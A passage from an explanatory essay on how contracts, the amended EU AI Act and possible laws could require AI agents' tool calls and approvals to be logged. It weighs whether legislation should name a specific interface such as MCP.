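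A buyer can turn guidance into an obligation by writing it into a contract. NIST Special Publication 800-171 recommends a set of security requirements, and a standard clause in US defence contracts requires companies that handle certain sensitive information to implement them. If NIST published similar requirements for agents, an agency could add them to its contracts in the same way.

The amended AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies its tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine. The company that made Carla's agent would therefore need such an agreement with a commercial reference-checking service, and could use it to secure access to the service's logs.

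The rule doesn't apply to tools released to the public under a free and open-source licence, so a volunteer who publishes a small MCP server doesn't have to negotiate with every company that uses it. But a provider that uses such a tool has to add any missing records itself or choose another tool.

What a buyer can require also depends on its bargaining power. A large bank may persuade a supplier to add a field for approvals, while a small shop will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms. If several large customers ask for the same field, the supplier may find it cheaper to offer it to everyone, including the shop. If each asks for a different one, the supplier may have to maintain several incompatible versions.

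### Should a law name the interface?

The strongest evidence for naming a log format in law is the delay to the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council postponed the duties for high-risk systems, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. Companies knew the required results but not what authorities would accept as proof. If the law had named a log format, they could have started building earlier and tested their systems against it. Small companies would have gained most, since they can't easily pay lawyers and engineers to work out what "appropriate" traceability means.

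A law that named MCP in 2025 might have required gateways to group calls by session identifier, which MCP's maintainers have since removed. Companies would have had to choose between using the current protocol and complying with the law until legislators changed it. Naming MCP would also have given its unelected maintainers influence over a legal duty. And a company could have logged every MCP call correctly while its agent did the important work through shell commands that those logs would miss.

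Legislators can reduce the risk that a law names an outdated interface by making that part of the law easy to update. EU law requires new phones to have a USB-C charging port, and allows the Commission to revise the technical details as charging technology changes. Phones are an easier case than AI agents, though, because an inspector can see whether the port is there and a phone usually has few other ways to charge.

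In July the EU's legislators removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for the plans by which providers monitor high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technologies used to define which systems an outside testing body is qualified to assess, so it adds no technical requirements for agents.

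Article 12's rules for remote biometric identification already contain a better compromise. The system must record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Companies may record these facts in any format, but an inspector can check whether each one is there.

A similar list for high-risk agents could include the tool, its arguments, the account it used, the result and the person who approved the action. Providers could get these facts from MCP, a hook or the receiving service, and could switch sources when a better interface appeared. The list would still need revision as agents changed, and it couldn't show whether the approver had understood the action. But if thousands of companies needed to record an approver, MCP's maintainers would have a much stronger reason to add the field than if one shop asked for it.
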